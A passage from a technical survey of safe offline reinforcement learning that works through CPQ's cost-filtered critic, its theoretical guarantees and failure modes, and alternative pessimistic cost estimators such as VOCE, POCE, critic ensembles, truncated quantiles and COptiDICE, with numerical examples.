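Even so, later methods have gone back to combining the two critics. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* puts an inflated cost critic into an ordinary Lagrangian objective and makes no other change to the policy update. It also lowers the reward estimates of the same suspect actions, which makes the method less dependent on λ. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty based on learned reward and cost critics to the training of a transformer that generates actions as a sequence. It reports better results than strong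 baselines across the 38 DSRL tasks. Neither method uses CPQ's critic, so the preliminary finding may well hold for CPQ, but it isn't a general argument against combined objectives.

### A reward backup that drops the future of high-cost actions

Xu and colleagues instead changed the target of the reward critic:

Qr(s,a) ← r + γ · E[1(Qc(s′,a′) ≤ l) · Qr(s′,a′)]

The indicator 1(·) equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the average runs over the next actions a′ of the current policy. Xu and colleagues call this the constraints-penalized Bellman operator. The policy update applies the same filter:

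maximise over π:  E[1(Qc(s,a) ≤ l) · Qr(s,a)]

where s comes from the dataset and a from the policy.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 2 on a logged step, with γ = 0.99 and a budget of 30. In the next state the policy chooses between two strides:

| Stride | Probability | Qc | Qr | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.7 | 24 | 180 | 1 |
| Vigorous | 0.3 | 45 | 300 | 0 |

The target is 2 + 0.99 × 0.7 × 180, or 126.7. An ordinary backup would also count the vigorous stride and give 215.8. In the policy update, this state contributes 0.7 × 180 = 126, and would contribute 180 if the policy always took the gentle stride. The update therefore shifts the policy toward the gentle stride, even though the vigorous stride has the higher reward estimate.

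Raising the vigorous stride's cost estimate from 45 to 450 would change none of these numbers, while the same increase would dominate a Lagrangian objective. But the filter is very sensitive to increases that push an ordinary action over the budget. If the gentle stride's estimate rose from 24 to 31, the target would drop from 126.7 to 2.

The backup filters only the next action, so a logged vigorous stride keeps its own reward and any permitted reward that follows. Its Qr can therefore still be high. The filter in the policy update stops the policy from choosing it.

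Over many backups, the reward critic learns to predict the discounted reward up to the first action that fails the test, as if the run ended there. For example, a robot that earns 2 at every step has a long-run value of 200 with a discount factor of 0.99. If 5% of its actions fail, the predicted value drops by about 83%, to 2/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or 33.6.

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents an online method that ends an episode as soon as the agent violates the constraint, which turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. CPQ applies a similar cutoff in the critic's targets, but bases it on predicted future cost rather than cost the agent has already incurred.

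### Why zero isn't always a low value

Xu and colleagues call zero a pessimistic estimate for the actions that fail, which is correct under their definition of the problem because rewards are never negative. Many tasks do have negative rewards. Suppose a delivery robot receives −1 for each step until it arrives, and a permitted route has a Qr of −60. A route that fails the cost test scores 0, which is higher, so the policy update favours the actions that the filter should exclude.

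Adding a constant to every reward fixes the sign, but if episodes vary in length, the robot now earns more reward by taking longer. The constant also changes how severely CPQ penalises failure, even in a task that never ends, where it doesn't change which policy is best. Adding 1 to each reward raises unfiltered values by 100 at γ = 0.99 but leaves the value of a failing action at zero.

Non-negative rewards don't settle the matter either. Sun and colleagues prove that their early-terminated problem has the same optimal policy as the constrained one if the reward after termination is small enough, and how small depends on the task. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* gives a sufficient condition for safe actions to rank above unsafe ones. If an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state after H steps, the reward credited at each step from then on has to be below

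r_max − (r_max − r_min)/γ^H

With rewards between 1 and 3 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.79 for H = 10, so zero is low enough. For H = 50 the limit is −0.31, so zero is too high. A robot that earns 3 per step for 50 steps and nothing afterwards collects a discounted total of about 118, more than the 100 it would collect by earning 1 per step forever.

CPQ can face the same kind of delay because its cost critic discounts future costs. For example, a route might incur no cost for 50 steps and then reach a state where the long-run cost is 45 whatever the robot does. At the start of the route, the estimated cost is 0.99⁵⁰ × 45, or 27.2, which is within the limit. Once the robot reaches that state, the estimate for every action is 45, which exceeds the limit.

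### A limit in every state instead of an average from the start

The robot on that route stays within the budget of 30, which limits the expected discounted cost from the start of a run. That cost is 27.2. CPQ applies the same limit to every action in every logged state, including states that a run reaches only after a long, low-cost beginning.

If the cost critic is accurate and every action the policy takes from the starting states passes the test, the policy meets the budget. Actions in other states don't need to pass, and requiring them to can exclude acceptable policies.

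CPQ also prevents the policy from mixing actions to meet the budget on average. Suppose a robot chooses once, at the start, between a route with a cost of 20 and a reward of 180 and a route with a cost of 40 and a reward of 300. Choosing each route with equal probability gives an average cost of 30, which meets the budget, and an average reward of 240. CPQ rejects the second route, so the robot gets a reward of 180.

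*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) describes a similar difference for individual steps. Under a constraint on the expected violation over an episode, a step below the threshold can offset a step above it. A step-wise constraint prevents this by counting only the excess. CPQ likewise doesn't let one action or state offset another. However, it isn't a hard constraint, because it checks a predicted total cost, and a high-cost step can pass if the steps after it have low costs.

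The filter ignores cost the robot has already incurred. If the robot has incurred a cost of 25 early in a run, the filter still allows actions with a predicted further cost of 30. If the test is accurate at the start of a run, the average cost across runs stays within budget, but an individual run can end far above it. Sun and colleagues argue that tasks with a budget need a state that includes the remaining budget and time. CPQ's policy receives neither, so it can't switch to lower-cost actions in response to a high-cost start.

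### States where every action fails

If every action the policy samples in a state has an estimated cost above the limit, that state contributes zero to the policy objective. An action with an estimated cost of 31 then scores the same as one at 300. A Lagrangian objective would still favour the action with the lower estimate, but CPQ's gives the policy no direction in which to improve.

Whether the policy can recover depends on how the update computes its gradient, and Xu and colleagues specify only that it uses policy gradient. There are two common forms:

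- A score-function gradient raises the probability of sampled actions in proportion to their score. It can recover if the policy happens to sample a passing action. If 1% of its actions pass, a batch of ten contains at least one about 10% of the time.
- A pathwise gradient follows the slope of the objective as the action changes. The indicator is flat everywhere except for a jump at the budget, so its slope carries no information about cost. An action with an estimate of 29.9 moves towards higher reward, possibly across the budget, and once it has crossed, the gradient is zero.

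In a neural network, updates for other states also change the policy here, which may free it or may not.

Cost inflation can produce such a dead end even when every action's true cost is within the limit. In the single-state example, both estimates exceed 30 because the policy takes the flagged action 5% of the time. Both actions then score zero, so nothing in the objective reduces that 5%, which keeps the ordinary action's estimate high. In real training, this is less likely if the cost critic's first predictions are close to zero, because most actions' estimates then start within the limit and the policy has time to learn before the inflation builds up.

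Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, measured what happens when a method gives no guidance in bad states. Their method, FISOR, enforces a hard constraint and first identifies the states from which no policy can avoid a violation. Maximising reward there is pointless, so in those states FISOR trains the policy to make the violation as small as possible. In one experiment they removed this objective by giving the states zero weight, and the normalized cost rose on all six car tasks:

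| Task | FISOR | Without the objective for infeasible states |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 |

Unlike CPQ, FISOR learns by weighted imitation of logged actions, and its infeasible states aren't the same as the states in which all of CPQ's sampled actions fail. But a zero weight in FISOR removes the training signal in much the same way as CPQ's filter does. A deployed car will sometimes end up in a bad state, and a policy that never learned to leave that state will keep incurring cost.

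### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Xu and colleagues prove two limits for CPQ as the number of iterations k grows. For every state s in the dataset:

1. lim V̂c(s) ≤ l
2. lim |Vr*(s) − V̂r(s)| ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)³ · G(ε) · √δ

V̂c and V̂r are the averages of the estimated cost and reward over the policy's actions. Vr* is the reward value of the best safe policy that the dataset supports, so the theorem makes no comparison with safe policies that use unlogged actions. The remaining factor is

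G(ε) = √((1 − γ)/γ) + √ε/g(ε)

Here ε is the lowest permitted ratio of an action's probability under the behaviour policy to its probability under the learned policy. The term g(ε) is the lowest frequency in the data of any state that the learned policy visits.

The theorem depends on two assumptions. The first is that the mean squared error of each fitting step is at most δ, for both the filtered and the ordinary backup. The second is about coverage: after m steps, no sequence of policies may reach any state more than f(m) times as often as it appears in the data, and a discounted sum of these factors must be finite. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the sum could be infinite if a single deterministic policy produced the data.

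The reward bound is too loose to predict anything about the robots. At their discount factor of 0.995, even with the second term of G set to zero, the right-hand side is about 2.3 million times √δ. No policy can collect more than 200 times the largest single-step reward, so the bound is informative only if the typical fitting error is below about 0.009% of that reward. The second term loosens the bound further, because g(ε) can't exceed one divided by the number of states the policy visits.

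The derivation also contains a slip. The proof in the appendix gives a factor of 1 − ε, but Xu and colleagues write ε instead when they carry the result into the theorem. With g held fixed, the printed bound wrongly shrinks as the filter admits more unusual actions. With 1 − ε, it shrinks as the policy's choices come closer to the data. This matters because they advise adjusting the detector's threshold d to make G small, which under the printed formula points towards a more tolerant detector.

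The one-line proof of the theorem's safety claim is that the limit on V̂c follows from the policy update. This is true if every logged state has at least one action that passes the cost test and has a positive reward value. Where all actions fail the test, the objective is zero for every policy, so a policy whose estimated cost is far above the budget maximises it as well as any other.

More importantly, this half bounds the estimated cost. To conclude that the true cost is within budget, the critic must not underestimate it:

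true cost from the start ≤ estimated cost from the start ≤ l

The theorem proves only the second inequality. Theorem 1 supports the first, but only when the data give exact Bellman targets. With sampling error, the winner's curse returns for actions that the detector classifies as familiar. Among those whose true cost is slightly above the budget, only the ones whose cost the critic underestimates pass the test. Xu and colleagues have therefore not proved their conclusion that "the safe constraint will be satisfied" after enough iterations.

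### The original experiments on three robots

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d. At γ = 0.995, the torque budget of 30 allows an average of 0.15 per step, half of what it would allow at γ = 0.99.

Xu and colleagues generated each mixed dataset with two policies, an unsafe one trained with PPO, a standard online algorithm, and a safe one trained with constrained policy optimization. They trained all methods on the same data and ran ten test episodes after every 5,000 training steps.

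CPQ satisfied the budget on all three robots and earned more reward than BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and BC-Safe. The fourth baseline, the game by Le and colleagues, diverged. The comparison with BC-Safe is the most informative, because BC-Safe had an advantage: it was given information about which transitions came from the safe policy. CPQ still earned more reward within the same budget, which means that it made use of the unsafe half of the data, as the method was meant to. Xu and colleagues tried four settings of the perturbation range or divergence threshold for the two Lagrangian baselines, so those baselines' poor results probably don't come from a single bad choice.

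But torque is a relatively easy cost to estimate because it depends directly on the action. A network that has learned that stronger torque costs more can extrapolate sensibly to torques outside the data, whereas collisions are rarer and depend on where the robot is. A robot can also apply almost no torque in any state, which makes it less likely that every action truly exceeds the budget. The rewards suit the filter too, at least in Hopper and Walker2d, whose standard versions include a bonus for each step the robot stays upright. These experiments therefore do little to test the filter's weaknesses, and CPQ did much worse on the broader DSRL benchmark.

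Xu and colleagues also trained CPQ with other values of the cost limit l and found that its policies stayed within them. They describe this as a way to derive policies with different safety requirements from one dataset, which BC-Safe can't do. Each new value of l requires retraining, since both critics and the policy depend on it. Zheng and colleagues later varied the cost limit in three environments and found that most methods with soft constraints were highly sensitive to it. In some cases, lowering the limit raised the final cost.

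When CPQ leaves part of its cost budget unused, Xu and colleagues blame the detector's false alarms and suggest more advanced detection, for instance with energy scores, which measure how unusual an input is for a neural network. But the filter could leave budget unused even without false alarms, because it applies the limit to each action and state separately, so the policy can't offset a high-cost choice with a low-cost one. A better detector would recover only the reward lost to false alarms.

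## Ensembles, quantiles and other ways to estimate cost pessimistically

CPQ raises an action's estimated cost when its detector flags the action as unusual. Other estimators raise it when the policy takes an action more often than it appears in the data, when several critics disagree about the action, or when its predicted cost varies widely. Each of these triggers misses some errors that another would catch. Much of the evidence comes from agents that kept collecting data while they learned, so it only partly applies to fixed datasets.

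### Raising the cost of actions the policy prefers

Xu and colleagues argued against reversing the signs in CQL's penalty to get a cost critic, but an online method had already done it. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train simulated robots that should fail as rarely as possible while they are still learning. A failure costs 1 and ends the episode, and every other step costs 0, so the critic estimates a probability of failure. Its loss is:

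loss = ½ · E[(Qc(s,a) − y)²] + α · (E[Qc(s,a)] − E[Qc(s,ã)])

The pairs (s,a) come from the replay buffer, which stores what the robot has tried so far, and ã comes from the current policy. This is CQL's two-sided penalty with the sign reversed, so each update adds α · (π(a|s)/πβ(a|s) − 1) to the Bellman target, where πβ is now the action frequencies in the buffer.

The objection to this formula was that it penalises a careful policy for ignoring the reckless half of the data. Online, this penalty shrinks as the robot adds its own careful steps to the buffer. If the policy always takes the careful action, the penalty on that action is α when half the steps in the buffer are careful, and 0.11α when 90% are. Offline, the dataset is fixed, so the penalty stays at α.

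Bharadhwaj and colleagues also use the critic to choose each action during data collection. The robot samples up to 100 actions from its policy and executes the one with the lowest estimate, whether or not that estimate is below a threshold of

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V̂)

where χ is the allowed probability of failure and V̂ the failure rate measured in the previous round of episodes. With γ = 0.99, χ = 10% and a measured rate of 6%, the threshold is 0.0004, so in a state where every action has an estimated failure probability of 1%, none of them passes and the robot takes the least bad. Picking the lowest of many noisy estimates invites the winner's curse. The lowest of 100 independent normal errors averages 2.5 standard deviations below zero, and the critic's overestimate has to make up for that.

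The paper's main theorem bounds the failure probability of each new policy, with high probability, by

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average overestimate of the cost advantage, which is the amount by which an action's cost exceeds the average for its state. The last term accounts for the change from the old policy to the new one, where δ limits the KL divergence between them and ε_C is the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, Δ would have to be 14 times ε_C to cancel the last term. It's also unclear what would produce such a large Δ. If the same critic estimates both the action's cost and the state's average, any overestimate they share is subtracted out.

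In five simulated domains, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. This reduction can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the method also resamples actions and limits each policy change. Both the threshold and the Lagrange multiplier depend on counting failures in the environment, which an offline learner can't do.

### A penalty that allows for sampling error

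In 2023, Guan, Chen and colleagues, in *VOCE*, brought a related penalty to fixed datasets. The name stands for variational optimization with conservative estimation. The reward critic uses CQL's two-sided penalty, but the cost critic has the same one-sided loss as CPQ, apart from a factor of ½ on the squared error. The penalty has a weight χ (unrelated to the failure probability above) and applies to actions from a distribution πR of "unknown" actions. The analysis goes further than CPQ's because it includes sampling error. The estimate is an upper bound on the true cost if, at every state-action pair,

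χ · πR(a|s)/πβ(a|s) ≥ K · c_max / ((1 − γ)√n)

where n is the number of times the pair occurs in the data, c_max the largest cost of a step and K a constant that depends on the required confidence.

The left side is the direct penalty, which must be very large to cover the worst plausible sampling error. With K = 1, c_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and 100 observations, the right side is 10. If every later action carries the same penalty, bootstrapping multiplies it by 100, and the estimate rises by 1,000, although no policy in this problem can cost more than 100. Keeping the total rise to 3, a tenth of the robot's budget of 30, would take about 11 million observations of the same pair.

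The condition also fails for any logged action that πR never selects, because that action's penalty is zero. Like CPQ's theorem, the proof excludes actions that never occur in the data, so it covers "unknown" actions only if there is some data on them.

VOCE uses its critics in a different way from CPQ. Each round first computes a target distribution over actions,

q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp[(Qr(s,a) − λQc(s,a))/η]

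and then trains the policy network to imitate q by supervised learning. A convex optimisation sets λ from the cost limit and η from a limit on how far q may move from the current policy. The word "variational" refers to q, an auxiliary distribution that the method optimises before it touches the network.

For example, take λ = 2, η = 2 and two strides that the current policy chooses equally often. The gentle one has Qr = 10 and Qc = 4, and the vigorous one has Qr = 14 and Qc = 5. Their combined scores are 2 and 4, so q gives the vigorous stride a 73% probability. If the penalty raises the vigorous stride's cost by 3, that probability drops to 12%. The increase wouldn't affect CPQ's filter as long as the estimate stayed within the budget. If the penalty raises both costs by 3, the probabilities don't change, but λ may then rise because the average estimated cost is higher.

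Guan and colleagues tested VOCE on four navigation tasks in which a point or car robot reaches goals or presses buttons. They collected their own datasets and varied the share of trajectories that met the cost limit. With shares of 80%, 60% and 40%, VOCE earned more reward than BCQ-Lag, COptiDICE and a constrained version of critic-regularized regression, another offline method. It stayed within the limit on the goal tasks but exceeded it on the button tasks when safe trajectories were scarce, though by less than the other three methods did. The baselines did not include CPQ, the method most similar to VOCE.

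Their ablation provides the most direct offline evidence for raising the cost estimate among the methods in this section. Without the cost penalty, reward stayed about the same or rose, and cost exceeded the limit in some tasks. The comparison uses three random seeds and measures the policy's cost rather than the critic's error.

VOCE did best when 70% to 90% of the trajectories were safe. Training it on only safe trajectories sometimes lowered reward and even raised cost. Perhaps a critic trained without high-cost trajectories has little data to show which actions to avoid, but Guan and colleagues don't test this.

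### Borrowing the highest cost in the data

A penalty in the loss keeps pushing until something stops it. Some of the same researchers avoided this in 2024 by giving each unseen action a definite target. Guan, Shen and colleagues, in *POCE* (primal policy optimization with conservative estimation), train the cost critic towards:

- c + γ · E[max over a′ of Qc(s′,a′)], if the action belongs to the behaviour policy's distribution
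- max over â drawn from πβ of Qc(s,â), if it doesn't

An unseen action thus gets the highest cost estimate among the actions that the behaviour policy might have taken in the same state. If the logged actions have estimates of 12, 18 and 26, the unseen one gets 26. This limits the inflation, but the pessimism then depends on the data containing high-cost actions. If only careful drivers passed through a state and their actions have estimates between 4 and 6, swerving off the road gets an estimate of 6.

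The first target has the opposite problem. It uses the next action with the highest cost instead of the one the policy would take. Suppose a state returns to itself and offers two actions, costing 0.1 and 0.4 per step. A policy that always takes the first has a true cost of 10 at γ = 0.99. Applied literally, the formula gives 39.7, because it uses a cost of 0.4 for every later step. Using the policy's next action would remove both this inflation and the protection it offers.

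POCE also enforces two limits together, one on the total cost and one on the cost of each state. The second matters because a low total can hide bad moments. In a navigation task where an online agent met its cumulative limit, the cost in a state still exceeded 0.6 more than 10% of the time. To turn the per-state limit into a total that a critic can predict, POCE adds the highest cost so far, M, to the state and charges only increases over it:

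D = max(c − M, 0)

If the costs of a run are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the increases in the highest cost so far are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.1. They sum to 0.6, the highest cost in the run. A second critic predicts this sum, whose expected value must stay within the per-state limit. The limit still applies to an average over runs, so a run that peaks at 0.1 can offset one that peaks at 0.9.

Guan and colleagues show that the cumulative limit holds automatically if the per-state limit is at most (1 − γ) times as large. For example, when γ = 0.99, a per-state limit of 0.3 or less is enough to guarantee a cumulative limit of 30.

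The policy update has no Lagrange multiplier. If both estimated costs are within their limits, it maximises reward, and otherwise it minimises one of the costs that exceed their limits. Unlike CPQ's filter, this update can still steer the policy towards lower cost when every action's estimated cost is too high. But if inflation keeps an estimate above its limit, as with the 39.7 in the example, the update never maximises reward. Guan and colleagues report competitive results overall, with the clearest advantage over the baselines in safety.

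### Disagreement between critics

All of the penalties so far require identifying unusual actions, or at least estimating how often the data contain them. Ensemble methods instead train several critics from different random starting points and use disagreement among them as a sign that an action is unusual. This assumes that the critics will agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they have to extrapolate.

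Suppose four cost critics predict 6, 7, 7 and 12 for an action, and the budget is 10. Their standard deviation is 2.35.

| Rule | Estimate | Within the budget of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.0 | Yes |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 10.3 | No |
| Maximum | 12.0 | No |

Which rule is right depends on how accurate the critic that predicted 12 is. If the true cost is 7, the two pessimistic rules reject a safe action because of one critic's error. If the true cost is 11, the mean rule accepts an action that exceeds the cost limit. The middle rule has a tunable margin, and in this example any margin below 0.85 standard deviations would accept the action.

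The maximum can be made more or less cautious only by changing the number of critics. With independent normal errors, the highest of two predictions is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true cost, the highest of four 1.03, and the highest of ten 1.54. With four critics, the maximum is therefore about as cautious as adding one standard deviation to the mean, but far more sensitive to a single outlier.

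Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use four cost critics and take the maximum. Their policy adapts to a new task by reading the history of its own recent episodes, with its parameters frozen. A shield then compares each candidate action with the budget that remains in the episode, B, and multiplies the action's weight by

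exp(−max(0, Q⁺c(s,a) − B)), where Q⁺c is the highest of the four predictions

For the action in the example and a remaining budget of 10, this factor is exp(−2), or about 0.14. The implementation is more lenient than the formula because it first multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task. This raises the threshold to at least 12.5, so an action with a maximum of 12 gets no penalty. This undoes part of the critics' pessimism before it reaches the policy.

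To see what the maximum contributes, Kwon and colleagues checked whether the estimate for each chosen action was at least as high as the observed cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state. An estimate that meets this condition doesn't fall short of its own forecast one step later. They ran the check on test tasks, three of which moved goals and obstacles from the centre of the map to the edges, while the other two (HalfCheetah and Ant) used new target speeds from the training range. The shortfalls are in each critic's own cost units:

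| Task | Condition met, mean | Condition met, maximum | Average shortfall, mean | Average shortfall, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169.0 | 67.2 |
| Point | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.053 | 0.248 |
| Car | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.104 |
| HalfCheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.257 | 0.386 |
| Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.089 | 0.719 |

Taking the maximum helped in three tasks and hurt slightly in two. It can hurt because it raises both sides of the comparison. Suppose a step costs 1 and discounting is negligible. If the mean estimates are 7 now and 6 in the next state, the condition holds exactly, since 1 + 6 = 7. If the maxima are 8 now and 9 in the next state, the current estimate is 2 short of the required 1 + 9 = 10.

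The check can also miss a critic that underestimates cost, because it compares the critic with itself and not with the true cost. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, a critic that is 5 too low in every state has a shortfall of only 0.005 per step.

In an experiment on DarkRoom, average cost was 1.24 with one cost critic, 1.36 with two and 0.92 with four, while return rose from 0.77 to 0.84 to 0.90. More pessimism alone should have lowered the return, so the larger ensemble presumably made the cost estimates more accurate as well as higher. The training algorithm uses as many reward critics as cost critics, which may account for some of the gain.

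On HalfCheetah, an overcautious shield cut cost by 81% compared with the unshielded baseline but also cut return by 39%. In about a fifth of the decisions made with budget remaining, none of the sampled actions passed the test, and sampling 16 actions instead of 8 made almost no difference. Before deployment, all of these critics trained on data that the agent kept collecting, so the results don't show how well an ensemble would do with a fixed dataset.

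### Discarding the lowest predicted costs

A quantile critic predicts a whole distribution of future costs, in the form of evenly spaced quantiles (also called atoms), instead of one average. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, build their method COX-Q on truncated quantile critics. The original technique pools the atoms of several reward critics and drops the highest to avoid overestimating reward. For cost, COX-Q drops the lowest. With N critics of M atoms each, sorted so that z₁ is the lowest, the estimate is

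(z₍k+1₎ + … + z₍NM₎) / (NM − k)

Suppose one critic predicts cost atoms of 0, 0, 2, 8 and 20, and another predicts 0, 1, 3, 10 and 26. The ten atoms average 7. Dropping the lowest two raises the average to 8.75, and dropping the lowest four raises it to 11.5, which is over a budget of 10. Because the truncated distribution is the training target, dropping atoms also raises the estimates for earlier states.

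Truncation raises the estimate only when the atoms are spread out. If all ten atoms were 7, dropping some of them would change nothing. The spread can come from too little data or from chance, and truncation treats the two alike. A crossing that has zero cost nine times out of ten and a high cost the tenth keeps a wide distribution however much data there is, so truncation keeps overestimating its cost. An untried action gets almost no margin if every critic predicts a narrow range around 7.

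Li and colleagues also compute an estimate that handles disagreement among critics and bad luck separately. At each quantile level, they take the mean μ and standard deviation σ across critics. A pessimistic version averages μ + βσ over only the highest-cost levels. The σ term accounts for disagreement, and restricting the average to those levels accounts for bad luck. An average over the worst outcomes is called a conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

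They needed this second estimate because truncation didn't suit every task. In the navigation tasks, costs and goal rewards are rare, and removing too many atoms can hinder learning. For those tasks, they pooled the atoms without truncating them and updated the policy and the multiplier with the CVaR-based upper bound on cost.

On the velocity tasks, where truncation stayed on, test costs quickly came close to zero, well below the limit of 5 per episode, and returns were high. On the navigation tasks, Li and colleagues compared the critics' predictions with the costs of recorded runs. The prediction error converged towards zero, while the baselines were overcautious or unstable. Early in training, though, the critics underestimated cost and the agent exceeded its cost limit. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, this underestimation is the main obstacle, rather than exploration.

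COX-Q learns online from off-policy data. It reuses transitions that older versions of the policy collected, but it also keeps adding new ones. Its results therefore don't establish how truncated quantile critics would perform offline, where the early underestimates might persist.

Factors other than the critics can also affect such comparisons, as a driving experiment shows. Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with a variant that used the same kind of quantile critics but a different exploration rule. In 2,000 overtaking runs, the variant had 97 collisions and COX-Q had 99, but the variant ran out of time in 887 runs and COX-Q in none. They trained each method only once on this benchmark.

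### When the critics share an error

Ensembles and pooled quantiles both assume that wrong critics are wrong in different ways. Write critic i's prediction as

Qc,i = Qc + b + e_i

where b is an error that all critics share and e_i is critic i's own. The spread of the predictions depends only on the e_i. If four critics predict 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 for an action whose true cost is 14, the mean is 8.05, the maximum 8.2, and the mean plus one standard deviation 8.16. All three rules accept the action under a budget of 10.

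The ten unseen actions from earlier show how quickly the protection fades. Each has a true cost of 12 against a budget of 10, and each critic's error has a standard deviation of 3. With four critics and the maximum rule, an action passes only if all four predictions are at or below 10. If errors are independent between actions, the chances are:

| Correlation between the critics' errors | A given action passes | At least one of ten passes |
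|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 71% |
| 1 | 25% | 95% |

At a correlation of 1, four critics are no better than one.

The correlation is probably high, because the critics usually learn from the same transitions. If the log contains no collision on a certain kind of turn, none of them has data from which to predict one. They often share targets as well. Kwon and colleagues train all four critics towards a single target, the higher prediction of two critics drawn at random, and both draws pick the same critic a quarter of the time. If that target is too low, all four learn the same error. Their critics also take the same learned state representation as input, so they all lack any information it omits.

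Li and colleagues name the main limitation of COX-Q as the high correlation between its critics' gradients, which arises because every critic learns from the pooled atoms. This correlation may suppress disagreement on inputs just outside the data, where disagreement would be most useful. CPQ's detector could still flag an action in that region because its output doesn't depend on whether the critics agree.

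One suggested remedy is random priors, which add a different fixed random function to each critic. Training cancels these functions where there are data but leaves them in place elsewhere, so the critics disagree about unfamiliar actions. The size of the disagreement depends on the random functions, not on the action's true cost. Practitioners still have to choose the scale of these functions, and offline they have no new runs to check it against.

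## How COptiDICE optimises visit frequencies under an upper bound on cost

COptiDICE gives each logged step a weight, so that the weighted log resembles the data a better policy would produce, and estimates that policy's cost as a weighted average of the recorded costs. CPQ, the ensembles and the quantile critics instead predict the cost of actions that the data may not contain, and raise the prediction in case it is too low. The weighted average can also be too low, so COptiDICE keeps an upper bound on it within the budget.

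### A linear program over visit frequencies

Instead of searching for a policy directly, COptiDICE searches for a stationary distribution d(s,a), the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over all steps t

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies sum to 1. The average cost under d is therefore 1 − γ times the discounted total, and the budget l becomes ĉ = (1 − γ)l. For the robot with a budget of 30 and γ = 0.99, ĉ is 0.3 per step.

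Lee and colleagues start from the standard linear program for a CMDP and add a penalty for departing from the data:

maximise over d ≥ 0:  E_d[R(s,a)] − α · D_f(d‖d^D)

subject to two constraints:

- Cost: E_d[C(s,a)] ≤ ĉ
- Flow, for every state s′: Σ d(s′,a′) = (1 − γ)p₀(s′) + γ · Σ d(s,a)T(s′|s,a)

Here d^D is the dataset distribution, p₀ is the probability of starting in a state, and T is the probability of moving from one state to another. The left-hand sum runs over the actions in s′, and the right-hand sum runs over all state-action pairs.

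The flow constraint requires the visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the arrivals. Without it, the program could put all the frequency on the most rewarding state, regardless of how the robot gets there. For example, a robot might never start in some state and be able to reach it only by a vigorous stride. If that stride makes up 20% of the robot's visits and the discount factor is 0.99, the state's frequency can be at most 0.99 × 0.2, or 0.198.

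Changing the policy in one state changes how often the robot reaches the others, so expected reward is a complicated function of the policy. But both reward and cost are simple weighted sums of the visit frequencies d. The program can also mix high-cost and low-cost behaviour, which CPQ's filter rules out. In the earlier example, where the two routes have costs of 20 and 40 and the budget is 30, the program's solution without the penalty would take each route half the time and earn the reward of 240 that CPQ misses.

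The penalty is an f-divergence, which is the average of f(d/d^D) over the data, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. In their tests on small problems, Lee and colleagues used f(x) = ½(x − 1)², which is zero when the new frequencies match those in the data and grows as the difference between them increases.

### From the Lagrangian to a weight for each logged step

Without the cost constraint, this is the problem that Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2021) solved in *OptiDICE*, and the solution carries over. It starts by attaching a multiplier λ to the cost constraint and a multiplier ν(s) to each state's flow constraint. Collecting everything that multiplies d(s,a) then gives

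e(s,a) = R(s,a) − λC(s,a) + γ · E[ν(s′)] − ν(s)

If we interpret ν(s) as the value of state s, then e(s,a) is an advantage. It measures how much the value of taking action a exceeds ν(s), with λ subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost.

The expression still contains averages over d, which the algorithm can't sample. Substituting d = w · d^D turns them into weighted averages over the data:

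minimise over λ ≥ 0 and ν, maximise over w ≥ 0:  E_D[w · e − α · f(w)] + (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀)] + λĉ

The weight w(s,a) is the distribution correction that gives the DICE family its name. The inner maximisation has an exact solution for each state-action pair. Setting the derivative e − α · f′(w) to zero gives

w(s,a) = max(0, (f′)⁻¹(e(s,a)/α))

which for the quadratic f is max(0, 1 + e/α). With α = 0.1, an advantage of 0.2 triples a step's weight, and an advantage of −0.1 or lower removes the step altogether.

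Substituting this formula for w leaves a single function of λ and ν to minimise. This function is convex because it is the maximum over w of the expression above, which is linear in λ and ν for any fixed w. In a tabular problem, every local minimum is therefore a global minimum. If ν is a neural network, this guarantee no longer holds, because the function isn't convex in the network's parameters, but the formula for w remains exact.

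A small example shows how the pieces fit together. A robot always returns to the same state and has two strides, each of which makes up half of the log. The budget ĉ is 0.2 per step and α is 0.1. The solution is λ = 2.75 and (1 − γ)ν = 0.675:

| Stride | Reward | Cost | R − λC | e | w | Share in the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1 | 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 75% |
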